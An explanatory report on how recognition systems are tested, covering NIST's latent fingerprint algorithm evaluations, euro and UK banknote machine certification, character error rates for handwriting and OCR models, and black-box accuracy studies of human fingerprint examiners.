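ROC, NEC and papil111 gain more from a long list and IDEMIA slightly less, but all four still miss at least 25% of the collection-exercise prints at rank 100. Searching again with a second vendor's program might identify more people than reading further down the first list. The cards are not enough to tell, because they give totals and do not show whether different programs miss the same prints.

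### What examiners' markings add

FBI examiners had marked features, including minutiae and in some cases the type of pattern, on 285 of the 516 solved-case prints. NIST ran these prints with the markings alone, the image alone and both.

| Missed at rank 1, 285 prints | Markings alone | Image alone | Image and markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics | 21.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| ROC | Cannot search | 1.1% | 1.1% |
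| IDEMIA | 23.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| NEC | 43.2% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| papil111 | No result | 9.8% | 9.5% |

Across the five programs, adding the markings to the image changes the total by a single print, in the papil111 results. Searches using only the markings do much worse. The markings reduce the print to a list of points, while the image also contains the ridges between them and any minutiae the examiner left out. Without an image, ROC's program failed to build a template from any of the 285 sets of markings.

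The markings show no clear benefit in searches with a threshold either. On all 516 solved-case prints, the markings cut the Innovatrics program's misses from 16 to 13 at a 1% false alarm rate but raised them from 11 to 13 at a 10% rate.

For prints like these, a laboratory could search the image first and have an examiner mark the print only if that search fails. It is hard to tell from this comparison whether marking helps with difficult prints, because the Innovatrics program missed only two of the 285 prints using the image alone, which left almost nothing for the markings to improve. NIST also notes that examiners may have had help from software when marking the prints. If so, the markings may partly repeat what a program would have found anyway.

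The collection exercise would be a better test. Certified examiners marked all of its prints by hand without seeing the matching exemplars, and the programs miss enough of the prints to leave room for real improvement. As of the July cards, NIST had published results for this set only from searches using the image alone.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

A laboratory that wants automatic decisions has to choose a score threshold before it knows what kind of prints it will search. For the Innovatrics program, the threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate is about 2.29 million on the solved cases, 2.22 million on the Defense Department prints and 1.93 million on the collection exercise, in units specific to the program. If the laboratory set its threshold on the collection-exercise prints and then searched prints like those in the solved cases, its false alarm rate would be almost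 2% instead of the intended 1%.

For papil111, by contrast, the threshold is higher on the collection exercise (0.56) than on the solved cases and the Defense Department prints (0.47 on both). A threshold from casework would produce more than 2% false alarms on the collection-exercise prints. Therefore, no general rule, such as lowering the threshold for difficult prints, would work for both programs.

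Some of this variation is due to chance. With 516 searches, the 1% threshold depends on about five scores, the highest among the wrong candidates, so a few different prints could change it. The Defense Department threshold depends on about 53 such scores and the collection-exercise threshold on about 23, so the gap between those two is less likely to be due to chance. An agency would need to set the threshold using a large sample of its own prints and check it again when its casework changes.

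Thresholds also exclude many correct matches on difficult prints. ROC's program puts the right person first for 66% of the collection-exercise prints, but with the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, it reports the right person for only 50%. For papil111 the figures are 49% and 20%. In many searches, then, the right person is on the list, but with a score too low to separate them from a stranger. An examiner reading the list could still recognize them, while a system that reported only high scores would leave them out.

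### Are solved cases easier because they were solved?

NIST must know who left a print to score a search for it. In the two FBI sets, examiners confirmed the match, so a print could be included only if someone had found the right person and the print was clear enough for an examiner to identify that person. If the FBI found these people through earlier database searches, the sets would leave out the prints on which search software fails.

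Suppose that 1,000 latent prints come from people in a database and that an old program finds 700 of them, which become the test set. A new program then finds 98% of those 700 and 40% of the other 300. Its miss rate is 2% in the test but 19% on all 1,000 prints. The test would also favour programs that work like the old one.

NIST does not say how investigators first found the people in the solved cases. Some may already have been suspects for reasons unrelated to fingerprints. That would weaken the effect but not remove it, because an examiner still had to be able to make the identification. Examiners can also be wrong, and when they are, a program's correct answer would be counted as a miss.

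The collection exercise avoids most of this problem because its prints did not have to come from solved cases. Its much higher miss rates would be expected if solved cases are unusually easy, but they do not prove this, because the prints may also differ in the surfaces touched, the pressure used or the recovery method. Some of the images contain overlapping prints or several touches. Casework as a whole could be easier or harder than the exercise.

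The evidence of selection within the solved cases is firmer. The 285 prints with markings are easier to match than the 231 without. Subtracting one group from the total shows that NEC's program misses 11 of the marked prints at rank 1 (4%) and 33 of the unmarked prints (14%). Innovatrics' program misses 2 (0.7%) and 7 (3%). Examiners may have chosen to mark the clearer prints, or the two groups may come from different kinds of case. Either way, an average over the marked prints understates the miss rate for the full set.

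### Checking claims of first place

Vendors often advertise results from that easier group. Innovatrics (2026) announced on 29 July that it ranked first among 12 vendors on four selected measures, including a rank-1 hit rate of 99.3%. All four figures match its card, and it leads the other four programs compared here on each of them. But the company did not mention that the 99.3% covers only the 285 marked prints, of which Innovatrics missed two and ROC missed three. It also left out the collection exercise, where its hit rate is 75%.

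A different selection would put a different vendor first. The Innovatrics program misses 3.10% of all 516 solved-case prints at a 1% false alarm rate. An earlier report, Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy*, listed a miss rate of 2.13% for the Chinese vendor HiSign on the same measure. In its *ELFT Evaluation* (2026), Neurotechnology claimed first place on both the solved cases and the collection exercise as of 28 April, before the July entries from Innovatrics and ROC.

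Small gains over time need the same caution. Early in 2026, Innovatrics had a rank-1 hit rate of 98.6%, which Biometric Update's *Innovatrics, ROC improve rankings in NIST ELFT* correctly attributed to the 285 prints. The rise to 99.3% amounts to two more rank-1 hits. Vendors can also try again on the same hidden prints. NIST's *[ELFT] innovatrics+0010 Results Posted* (2026) invited Innovatrics to resubmit from 27 May. Vendors never see the prints, but when one print separates the leaders, a vendor that enters several versions and advertises the best will sometimes gain a place by luck.

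Claims about speed also go out of date quickly. IDEMIA said its program had the shortest average search time, at about two minutes, compared with six for the next-fastest, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia emphasizes speed advantage in latest NIST ELFT fingerprint evaluation* (2026). But ROC's July entry averaged 102 seconds.

### From an algorithm to an installed system

NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)* describes its test as one of the algorithms at the core of an AFIS, "not the system itself". An installed system's results also depend on how well technicians photograph the latent print, how good the agency's exemplars are and which filters the operator applies. ELFT counts misses only in searches where the right person is in the database. In casework that person may not be in the database, in which case no algorithm can find them.

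Some of these omissions make the software look worse than it would be in use, since examiners often search the same print several times, while ELFT scores a single attempt. Others make it look better, because the FBI's gallery is about 125 times the size of the test database and has correspondingly more close non-matches. ELFT uses only one size of database, so its results do not show how quickly misses increase as a database grows.

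An agency may also be unable to use a program as NIST tested it because the searches require too much computing. On a single processor core, the Innovatrics program took an average of 3.3 hours per search, about 118 times as long as ROC's. If search time grew in proportion to the database, the FBI's 24,800 latent searches a month would occupy about 14,000 cores with the Innovatrics program and about 120 with ROC's. Narrowing the search or using a fast index would reduce computing time but could raise the miss rate. NIST also warns that vendors may build the test database in a form designed for the evaluation, which may differ from the form they install for customers.

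## Tests of banknote machines and handwriting readers

NIST publishes miss rates for the fingerprint programs it tests. Central banks publish less about banknote machines, listing only the models that passed. Developers of handwriting readers publish error rates, but usually as an average over all characters, which gives a wrong digit in a sum of money the same weight as a wrong letter in a word.

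### How a euro machine has to sort notes

The European Central Bank (2010) set the rules for euro notes in Decision ECB/2010/14, and its *Cash handling* lists amendments from 2012, 2019 and 2025. The rules apply to banks, shops, casinos and other businesses that put notes they have received back into circulation. These businesses must have each note checked for authenticity and fitness, either by a trained employee or by a type of machine that a national central bank has tested.

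An employee's check is enough for notes handed out over the counter, but a cash machine may normally dispense only notes that a tested machine has classified as genuine and fit. Exceptions apply to small remote branches, where staff may judge fitness (but not authenticity) by hand, and to emergencies that disrupt the supply of notes. Businesses must also keep the factory settings that passed the test unless the central bank agrees to stricter ones, so a bank cannot reduce customer complaints by making its machines more lenient.

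An annex to the decision, *Classification and treatment of euro banknotes by customer-operated machines*, defines five categories for machines that take deposits from identifiable customers.

| Category | What the machine finds | Where the note goes | The depositor's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not recognised | A foreign note, the wrong format, a large missing part or a feeding error | Back to the customer | The customer keeps the note |
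| 2. Suspect counterfeit | The right image and format, but a security feature is missing or clearly out of tolerance | National authorities | Not credited |
| 3. Not clearly authenticated | The right image and format, but wear or small deviations prevent the machine from recognising every feature | National central bank | May be credited |
| 4a. Genuine and fit | Every check passed | Back into circulation | Credited |
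| 4b. Genuine and unfit | Authentic, but failed a fitness check | National central bank | Credited |

Category 3 is a form of referral, and most of the notes in it are just worn out. The bank may credit the customer before anyone has determined whether the note is genuine, but it must keep the account holder's details for eight weeks or pass them on with the note. The machine must also keep category 2 and 3 notes if the customer cancels the deposit. Otherwise a forger could test a counterfeit and then cancel to get it back.

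The business that runs the machine must hand over doubtful notes immediately, and within 20 working days at the latest. Under the wording the European Central Bank (2025) adopted in October 2025, suspect counterfeits go to the responsible national authorities, with any available information about the account holder, while category 3 notes go to the national central bank. The same duty applies when a trained employee, rather than a machine, identifies a note as doubtful.

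### Genuine notes among the suspects

In some euro countries, a high percentage of suspect notes turn out to be genuine. The European Central Bank gave this as its reason for the 2025 amendment, because customers were waiting for their money while the authorities examined genuine notes.

Bayes' theorem predicts this result when counterfeits are rare. The ECB counted 14 counterfeits for every million genuine notes in circulation in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Counterfeit euro cases drop to record low, but vigilance urged by ECB*. If deposits contained the same proportion, and a machine caught every counterfeit but failed 1% of genuine notes (the most the Eurosystem's test allows for a customer-operated machine), about one in 700 of the notes it failed would be counterfeit. The share among category 2 notes should be higher, because many of the genuine notes that fail will fall into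 categories 1 and 3.

The European Central Bank (2019) allowed businesses to run category 3 notes through a second tested machine. This was because some machines store these notes in the same stack as good ones, and central banks were receiving genuine notes unnecessarily. The 2025 amendment extends this to suspect counterfeits, but only in countries where the central bank has authorised it.

If both machines flag a note as suspect, it goes to the national authorities. If the second machine passes it, the bank can credit the customer, but the note must still go to the central bank and may not return to circulation. A mistake by the second machine could therefore give a depositor credit for a counterfeit, but would not pass the counterfeit on to another customer. The rule lets a bank use any tested type of machine for the second check, including the type that first flagged the note, although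 a different type would probably clear more genuine notes.

### What the Eurosystem tests

The Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries) tests each type of machine with a standard deck. The deck contains genuine notes, counterfeits that are common in circulation, and "additional documents", which the Eurosystem makes to imitate certain properties of euro notes. A national central bank can add recent counterfeits from its own country. Testers feed in every denomination, series and orientation that the machine supports.

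The ECB publishes these pass marks:

| Measure | Pass mark | Machines covered |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeits and additional documents classified as genuine | None | All |
| Notes of an unsupported denomination, series or orientation | All rejected | All |
| Genuine notes classified as fit | At least 90% | All |
| Genuine notes not classified as genuine | At most 1% | Customer-operated |
| Counterfeits placed in category 2 or 3 | At least 90% | Customer-operated, with tracing |
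| Unfit notes classified as fit | At most 5% | Machines that check fitness |
| Category 2 and 3 notes linked to the account holder | All | Customer-operated |

The test allows no false acceptances but some false refusals, which suits a task where a wrongly accepted note can reach another customer. However, a deposit machine can pass even if it puts up to a tenth of the counterfeits in category 1 and returns them to the customer. The bank loses nothing, but the customer can try to spend them elsewhere.

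A pass is hard to convert into an error rate because the ECB's description of the procedure does not give the number of counterfeits in the deck, which the 3/n bound requires. The deck also shares a weakness with NIST's solved cases, in that a counterfeit can enter it only after somebody has recognized it as fake. A forgery good enough to deceive both people and machines would therefore be missing. The Eurosystem's own imitations may partly fill this gap if they resemble what forgers make next.

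### How long a pass lasts

The European Central Bank removes a machine type from its list, *Successfully tested types of banknote handling machine*, 12 months after the month of its test unless the type has passed another. A type also comes off the list if it fails a retest, or if the manufacturer refuses to present it for one. Any software or hardware update that affects how the machine authenticates or sorts notes requires a new test.

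The Eurosystem updates the test deck about every two months, so there may be six new versions between annual tests. The 2010 decision partly addresses this gap by requiring the ECB to remove a machine type from the list, even before its year has run out, if it can no longer detect every counterfeit known to the Eurosystem.

The ECB warns that its published results show only that a type of machine could detect the counterfeits in the deck on the day of the test. They do not show whether it can detect counterfeits that the Eurosystem does not yet know about. Under a disclaimer on the list, the central banks do not guarantee continuous, error-free detection, manufacturers are responsible for regular retests, and distributors and users are responsible for updating the machines they sell or operate.

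A pass also applies to a type of machine rather than to each individual machine. Some models have never been tested and are listed because the manufacturer has guaranteed in writing that their hardware and software match those of a tested model. National central banks can inspect machines in use without notice and take away samples of the notes they have processed. If they find a breach, they can stop the business from recirculating the affected denomination until it has corrected the problem. These inspections can reveal problems that a laboratory test of a new machine cannot, such as a dirty sensor or an old software version.

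### Shop detectors and readers for blind people

The European Central Bank's *Testing of banknote authentication devices* requires the simpler detectors that shops use to detect every counterfeit in the test deck and accept at least 90% of the genuine notes. The test uses 20 fit notes for each denomination and series. Because this sample is small, a device that accepted all 20 notes of one denomination could still refuse up to 14% of such notes in use, at 95% confidence.

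The ECB advises shops that counterfeit detectors cannot entirely replace the user's own judgment of the security features. Some blind people use a currency reader, a small device or phone app that announces the value of a note. They cannot check its answer by eye, as a sighted cashier can with a refused note. The most important error for them is a wrong value, such as a €10 note announced as €50. The Eurosystem's test does not measure this error because it checks only whether the device separates genuine notes from counterfeits.

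When a currency reader has a low-confidence result, an error signal is safer than a best guess. The user can respond to an error signal by turning the note round, flattening it or asking someone, but has no reason to do so after a confident wrong answer. Buyers therefore need separate figures for how often the reader announces a wrong value and how often it announces none, not just a single accuracy figure.

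Ease of use can also matter more than a detector's test score. The European Central Bank does not test ease of use, but its *List of successfully tested banknote authentication devices* includes remarks about some detectors. Certain models accept notes in only one orientation, and some do not clearly show which one. A cashier can learn the right orientation by trial and error, but this restriction would be a serious obstacle for someone who cannot see which way up the note is.

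### Self-certification in the United Kingdom

In the euro area, a national central bank tests banknote handling machines. Since February 2021, manufacturers in the UK scheme have been able to certify their own machines in their own facilities, according to the Bank of England's *Testing automatic banknote handling machines*. UK Finance's *Framework for the Testing of Automated Banknote Handling Machines* allows the same for Scottish and Northern Irish notes.

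Under the Bank of England's *Framework for the Testing of Automatic Banknote Handling Machines* (2022), the Bank sends the manufacturer a pack of counterfeits, the manufacturer runs them through the machine, and a senior manager or director signs a form with the result. The Bank can then ask for the machine to audit the result, and the manufacturer has six weeks to deliver it. High-speed sorters are exempt from this requirement because they are too large to move. The framework does not commit the Bank to any number of audits. Manufacturers can still choose to have a machine tested at the Bank's site in Debden, Essex.

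The framework gives more detail about its test pack than the ECB does. The pack includes at least five notes from each of the classes of counterfeit that made up 90% of all those found in the previous 12 months. It also includes at least one note from every other class the Bank considers relevant, and at least five from any class that is rare but threatening. The Bank also makes artificial counterfeits to simulate future threats. Machines must reject or separate all of these notes, in every orientation the machine accepts.

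A machine that catches all five counterfeit notes tested from one class will probably catch most of the rest of that class, but this result is almost no evidence of whether it will catch a different forger's notes.

The UK test is stricter than the Eurosystem's in one respect. It requires a customer-operated business machine to retain every counterfeit in the pack, rather than at least 90%, with narrow exceptions for withdrawn series and for objects that the machine cannot identify as a single, valid item.

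The UK test is much weaker for genuine notes. The Bank uses five or ten notes of each design to check that the machine is set up correctly, and there is no pass mark. A manufacturer certifying its own machine can skip this check if it has no genuine notes available that day and states in writing that the machine accepts them correctly. The Bank says the framework does not assess performance on genuine notes and asks businesses to test that themselves. A machine on the list could therefore catch every known counterfeit but refuse one genuine note in ten.

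A manufacturer that certifies its own machine with the Bank's pack can adjust the machine until it rejects every note in the pack, whereas NIST's vendors never see the prints they are tested on. This adjustment is useful for counterfeits already in circulation, because the machine will then catch them in shops too. But it defeats much of the purpose of the artificial counterfeits, since a machine tuned to those notes may be no better at detecting a real new forgery. The Eurosystem's tests are not fully blind either, because its central banks carry them out in cooperation with manufacturers.

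For each machine on the UK list, the Bank publishes the version and date of the test pack it passed and of the latest pack, a practice that would be worth copying. A business can use these to see whether its machine has been tested against recent counterfeits. It can also compare the listed software version with the one it has installed. Since January 2024, the framework has required every machine to catch all the circulating and artificial counterfeits. It has also required new models to have a minimum set of sensors since that date, and this requirement will extend to existing models from January 2029. A machine's sensors may be a better guide than the test pack to how well it will detect future forgeries, because a software update cannot make it measure something its sensors cannot detect.

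### Building a postal test deck

Whether a banknote is counterfeit is a matter of fact, but people can disagree about the correct reading of a handwritten envelope. Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju's *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* described how the US Postal Service and a research centre in Buffalo planned to deal with such disagreements.

A proposed test deck would contain one million handwritten images in two sets of 500,000. The first set would have 25,000 images from each of 20 selected sites, and the second would come from 100 other locations. At least 250,000 machine-printed addresses would be mixed in, because the system also had to tell handwriting from print.

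The plan was to select 50,000 images at random from each handwritten set and have people establish the correct answer for each, a process called "truthing". Two people read each image independently, and a third settles any disagreement. All three can consult the postal address database.

The encode rate, or read rate, is the share of images for which the system returns a delivery code. Testers can measure it on all 500,000 images because they don't need to know the correct codes. The error rate is the share of returned codes that are wrong, so testers can measure it only on the 50,000 truthed images, for which the correct codes are known. If a system encoded 30,000 of these images and got 1% wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9% to 1.1%. With 300 encoded images and three errors, it would run from about 0.2% to 2.9%, too wide to show whether the system met a strict limit.

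The correct codes in a truthed deck can go out of date because postal services add new addresses, change postcodes and reassign post office boxes. Lawson and colleagues therefore insist that the system under test use a database from the same date as the one the truthers used. The test also needs rules for incomplete or ambiguous addresses, because otherwise a system could lose marks for choosing one of two reasonable answers.

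One time-saving method is to have the address reader propose an answer, which a person then confirms or corrects. If the person accepts a plausible mistake, it becomes the official answer, and the test will count the same mistake as correct. Having someone else read a sample of these images without seeing the machine's suggestion would show how often this happens.

### Why the read rate and error rate belong together

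Moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other. AddressScript, an early program for handwritten American addresses, read 64% of them within the permitted error rate. That figure comes from an old generation of software, but a read rate at a fixed limit on errors is still the right way to report performance.

Two hypothetical readers, each processing 10,000 letters, show how much the pairing matters. As in the earlier example of Chow's rule, keying a letter costs 5 cents and an error costs a dollar.

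| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters encoded | 9,000 | 6,400 |
| Wrong codes | 270 | 64 |
| Errors as a share of encoded letters | 3% | 1% |
| Cost of keying the rest | $50 | $180 |
| Cost of errors | $270 | $64 |
| Total | $320 | $244 |

Reader B is cheaper to run, although a vendor could advertise Reader A for its 90% read rate. If an error cost only 50 cents, Reader A would be cheaper, at $185 compared with $212 for Reader B. The postal service would need more than either rate alone to decide which reader to buy.

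The error rate also depends on the denominator. Reader B's 64 errors are 1% of the letters it encoded but 0.64% of all letters. A vendor that divides by all letters gets a lower error rate because its system refuses more of them.

### What a character error rate measures

An address reader returns a code that is right or wrong, but a program that transcribes a whole page will nearly always make some mistakes, so researchers count them. The character error rate is the smallest number of single-character substitutions, insertions and deletions that would turn the program's text into the correct text, divided by the number of characters in the correct text.

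Suppose a receipt reads "Paid 150 on 12 May", which has 18 characters including spaces, and the program returns "Pad 750 on 12 Mayy". It left out an "i", replaced "1" with "7" and added a "y". Three errors in 18 characters give a character error rate of 16.7%. The word error rate applies the same method to whole words, and here it is 60% because three of the five words are wrong.

The character error rate counts all wrong characters equally. If a machine reads "Paid 150 on 12 May" as either "Payd 150 on 12 May" or "Paid 750 on 12 May", it makes one error in 18 characters, a rate of 5.6%. Anyone would understand the misspelling, but the wrong digit multiplies the payment by five, and nothing in the sentence suggests that it is wrong. On a page of 2,000 characters, that digit would add only 0.05 percentage points to the error rate.

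Small error rates also add up across the digits of a number. If a program misreads 1% of characters and its errors are independent, it will get at least one digit wrong in 7.7% of eight-digit dates. An archive that needs reliable dates, or a bank that needs reliable amounts, should therefore ask what share of whole dates or amounts the program reads correctly.

### Recent results

Many recent systems are vision-language models, which take an image and generate text. Some are general-purpose and can also answer questions or describe photographs, while others specialise in documents. They generate each piece of text from both the image and the text they have already produced, so context can help them read a faint or untidy word.

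Handwriting readers still had difficulty with old handwriting in 2025. *CHURRO* (2025) tested models on a collection of historical documents spanning 22 centuries and 46 language groups. The best commercial model in the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.6% on handwritten pages and 80.9% on printed ones. A small model that the researchers trained on the collection scored 70.1% and 82.3%, at less than a fifteenth of the cost.

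These scores measure similarity, so a perfect transcription would score 100%. Like the character error rate, they are based on a count of character changes, but this count is normally divided by the length of the longer text, so a score of 63.6% does not exactly equal a character error rate of 36.4%. The collection is far more varied than the forms or cheques that a single bank receives, and Google has since released newer models. The results are therefore limited evidence of how accurately a current model would read a modern form. They are better evidence that handwriting is harder to read than print and that training on similar documents helps.

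Tests on typed and printed pages show in more detail what kinds of mistakes the models make. These tests do not measure error rates for handwriting, but the models generate text from an image in the same way for both. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) used 175 images of documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973–1985. Most are typewritten, some with handwritten notes, and all come from poor microfilm scans. Because the archive is sensitive, the researchers tested only models they could run on their own computers, which excluded the leading commercial models.

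| System | Type | Median character error rate | Mean character error rate | Mean word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General-purpose model | 1.7% | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3.6, ordinary mode | General-purpose model | 2.0% | 9.2% | 18.6% |
| Surya-OCR | Specialised model | 4.0% | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| DocTR | Traditional recognition | 5.7% | 10.2% | 31.4% |
| Tesseract | Traditional recognition | 11.9% | 20.9% | 41.2% |

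Qwen in reasoning mode makes less than a third as many character errors as DocTR on the median page, but its mean error rate is slightly higher because it fails almost completely on a few pages. If nine pages in ten had an error rate of 1.7%, for example, the tenth would need a rate of about 96% to produce that mean. An archive that looked only at the median would not know to search for these pages.

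The models sometimes left out large parts of a page or repeated the same text endlessly, often where the original had a long row of dots. These failures are easy to find, because a program could flag transcriptions that are much too short or too repetitive. Dotted lines are common on forms, so a test of these models for use on forms should include some.

Short entries may be another weak point. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared a version of Qwen with TrOCR, a program built only to recognise text, on about 10,000 lines from old English printed books. They had trained both on similar material. Qwen's overall character error rate was 0.60% and TrOCR's was 1.05%. Qwen got 9.2% of words wrong on short lines and 2.3% on long ones, while TrOCR got 15.3% and 3.6% wrong. The overall figures largely hide this difference because they give long lines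 more weight. Like a short line in a book, an amount or a date in a box on a form has little surrounding text to help the model.

### Doubt and plausible errors

Older recognition programs tend to make obvious errors. If a program reads "house" as "hcuse", a spelling checker will catch it and a proofreader will probably notice. A vision-language model's errors are more likely to be real words that fit the sentence. Vesalainen and colleagues found that Qwen sometimes modernised old spellings without any indication, while TrOCR kept them more faithfully but was more likely to follow one mistake with others further along the line.

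Gardella and colleagues found more serious cases, in which models added text that was not on the page or changed the meaning by replacing words. They note that names and dates are especially prone to these errors because the surrounding words give few clues to them. A model can work out a blurred word in "the prisoner was taken to the ___", but it can't use grammar to tell whether he was taken there on the 12th or the 17th.

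Instructions to flag uncertainty did not solve the problem. Where a model accepted free-form instructions, the researchers told it to preserve the original spelling, not to invent missing text, and to write "[ilegible]" (Spanish for "illegible") where it could not read something. Qwen in reasoning mode still corrected one misspelling, "avejas", and left another, "permamentes", unchanged. As a group, the vision-language models also repeatedly invented text and changed meanings. The absence of an "[ilegible]" mark therefore does not guarantee that the model could read the words.

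A test for amounts or dates should count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, as postal tests do with the read rate and the error rate. Suppose one model transcribes 970 of 1,000 handwritten amounts correctly and gets 30 wrong without marking any as doubtful. Another gets 940 right and 5 wrong, and marks 55 as illegible. The first has higher accuracy, but a bank using it would enter 30 wrong amounts without knowing which they were. With the second, staff would key in 55 amounts by hand, and only 5 wrong amounts would get through unmarked. The test should also include some items that no person can read, because any confident answer on those is a guess.

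## Controlled tests of human examiners

Tests of fingerprint examiners, like tests of transcription programs, have to count refusals as well as right and wrong answers. Researchers usually run black-box studies, in which they give examiners pairs of prints, knowing which pairs match, and score the examiners' conclusions without asking how they reached them. In the three best-known American studies of latent prints, examiners rejected true matches more often than they accepted false ones. The published rates of false identification range from 0.1% to 4.2%, and much of that range comes from differences in how the researchers counted.

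### The FBI-Noblis test

After the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the 2004 Madrid train bombings, a committee at its laboratory recommended controlled tests of examiners. This led to *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), a joint study by the FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research organisation. The study tested 169 practising examiners with software that displayed one latent print and one exemplar at a time. Each examiner received about 100 pairs from a pool of 744 (520 mated and 224 nonmated) and had several weeks to complete them, but could not go back to an earlier pair.

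The researchers chose the nonmated pairs from difficult comparisons found in searches of the FBI's database, which then held the prints of 58 million people. These pairs therefore resembled those an examiner sees on a real candidate list.

Examiners made 6 false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers (0.15%, reported as 0.1%). They made 450 false exclusions, or 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. Both rates cover only latent prints that the examiner had judged good enough for an identification.

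Five examiners made all the false identifications, but 85% of the participants made at least one false exclusion. Yet 65% said they were unaware of ever having wrongly excluded anyone after their training. Examiners would seldom learn of such errors in casework, because many agencies do not verify exclusions.

The false identifications involved five latent prints, four of which came from galvanized metal treated with superglue fumes and a light powder. In these images the ridges often appeared light instead of dark, against a complicated background. False exclusions occurred on half of the mated pairs that examiners compared. The pairs that caused the most trouble were usually distorted, so that the ridges seemed to flow in a different pattern. Examiners' difficulty ratings were a good but imperfect guide to whether an exclusion was correct. They rated 13 of the 450 false exclusions as very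 easy or obvious.

### Wrong names in Miami-Dade

In the Miami-Dade police laboratory's study, *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014) sent 109 examiners 80 latent prints. For each latent print, examiners had to search all the finger and palm prints supplied from three people. The person who left the print was among the three for 56 of the latent prints and absent for the other 24.

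Pacheco and colleagues reported that examiners reached 4,536 conclusions, including 42 false identifications and 235 false exclusions. The false identification rate was 3.0%, about 20 times the FBI-Noblis figure, and the false exclusion rate was 7.5%. Without the inconclusive results, the rates were 4.2% and 8.7%.

The researchers suspected that many of the 42 false identifications were clerical errors, but they could not be certain. Their counts give this explanation some support. In 39 of the 42 cases, the right person was among the three, but the examiner reported another. None of the 39 involved the latent prints that a panel of experts had rated hardest to compare, and 19 involved prints in the easiest group. When the right person was absent, examiners made only 3 false identifications in 1,359 conclusions, or 0.2%, which is close to the FBI-Noblis result.

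The 3.0% also has an odd denominator of 1,398 conclusions, which combines the 1,359 from latent prints without a source with 39 of the errors themselves. It leaves out 3,138 conclusions in which an examiner could have named the wrong person and did not. Dividing the 42 errors by all 4,536 conclusions gives 0.9%. Clerical errors still matter, because a wrong label on a real report could lead to the arrest of the wrong person, but a second examiner should catch them more easily than errors caused by a misleading resemblance.

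In the next phase, Pacheco and colleagues sent identifications to other examiners, who knew the first examiner's conclusion and had to agree or disagree. Nobody agreed with a false identification, so the reported false identification rate after verification is 0%, but this is based on only 15 decisions about false identifications. Even if second examiners accepted 18% of false identifications, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no acceptances in 15 decisions.

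The false exclusion rate was 2.9% in the verification phase, compared with 7.5% before. The difference can't be credited to verification, because the second examiners saw only mated pairs that somebody had already identified, which left out many of the difficult pairs on which the first examiners had failed. Even on these easier pairs, the second examiners wrongly excluded 15 of 517 correct identifications and called another 15 inconclusive.

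### Comparisons from the FBI's current database

By the 2020s the FBI had replaced the database used for the 2011 test with a larger one and adopted a better search program. Both changes could produce closer non-matches, so Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues repeated the test with exemplars from searches of the new system (*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, 2025). They assigned each of 156 examiners 80 nonmated and 20 mated pairs, from a total of 300, and collected 14,224 responses. About two-thirds of the pairs in the 2011 test were mated, so the new mixture is closer to what examiners see in candidate lists, where nearly every exemplar comes from the wrong person.

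*Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) gives the number of responses of each kind, so readers can see the counts behind the published percentages.

| Examiner's response | Mated pairs (2,830 responses) | Nonmated pairs (11,394 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
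| Latent print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The 0.2% rate represents 23 false identifications. According to *Episode 282* (2025), from a podcast by two fingerprint specialists, one participant made 13 of them. If that person completed all 80 nonmated pairs, their false identification rate was about 16%, while the other 155 participants had a combined rate of about 0.09%. A court can therefore learn little about an individual examiner from the 0.2% average, because that examiner's rate is probably lower but might be much higher.

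Some sources also report a rate of 0.29% for the same test. The 0.2% rate is the 23 errors divided by all 11,394 responses to nonmated pairs. About 7,950 of those responses were exclusions, so counting only identifications and exclusions leaves about 7,980 conclusions and gives an error rate of 0.29%. Leaving out the no-value responses but keeping the inconclusive ones gives 0.24%.

The rate of false identification was somewhat higher in the new test (0.24%) than in 2011 (0.15%), when latent prints of no value are excluded from both. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence of an increase, which is a fair reading because one participant made over half the errors in the new test and the 2011 rate was based on only six errors. They suggest that the precautions some agencies take with large-database searches may be working, but the test could not isolate the effect of those precautions because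 the examiners and the prints had also changed.

False exclusions fell from 7.5% to 5.0% on the same basis. Here, too, the prints differed between the tests, so examiners may not have improved.

Participants in both FBI tests saw one pair at a time, without a score or a rank. The results therefore do not reflect how an exemplar's position on a candidate list might influence the examiner.

### Which errors a second examiner repeats

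The earlier calculation of how much a second check adds depended on how often two examiners make the same error. These tests can measure that rate because many examiners compared each pair.

In the 2011 test, no two examiners made the same false identification. A large majority of examiners correctly excluded five of the six falsely identified pairs, and most called the sixth inconclusive. Ulery and colleagues concluded that blind verification should be highly effective against such errors. In the 2025 test, nobody repeated another examiner's false identification either. An average of about 75 examiners saw each nonmated pair, so other examiners had roughly 1,700 chances to repeat the 23 errors.

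However, those 1,700 chances come from at most 23 pairs. Even if 12% of the pairs that provoke a false identification were so misleading that other examiners would readily repeat it, there would be a 5% probability of finding none among 23. One participant made 13 of the errors, which probably had more to do with that person than with the prints. If those are excluded, the share could be as high as 26% by the same calculation. The tests are good evidence that most false identifications are individual lapses, but they can't rule out a minority of pairs that many examiners would misidentify.

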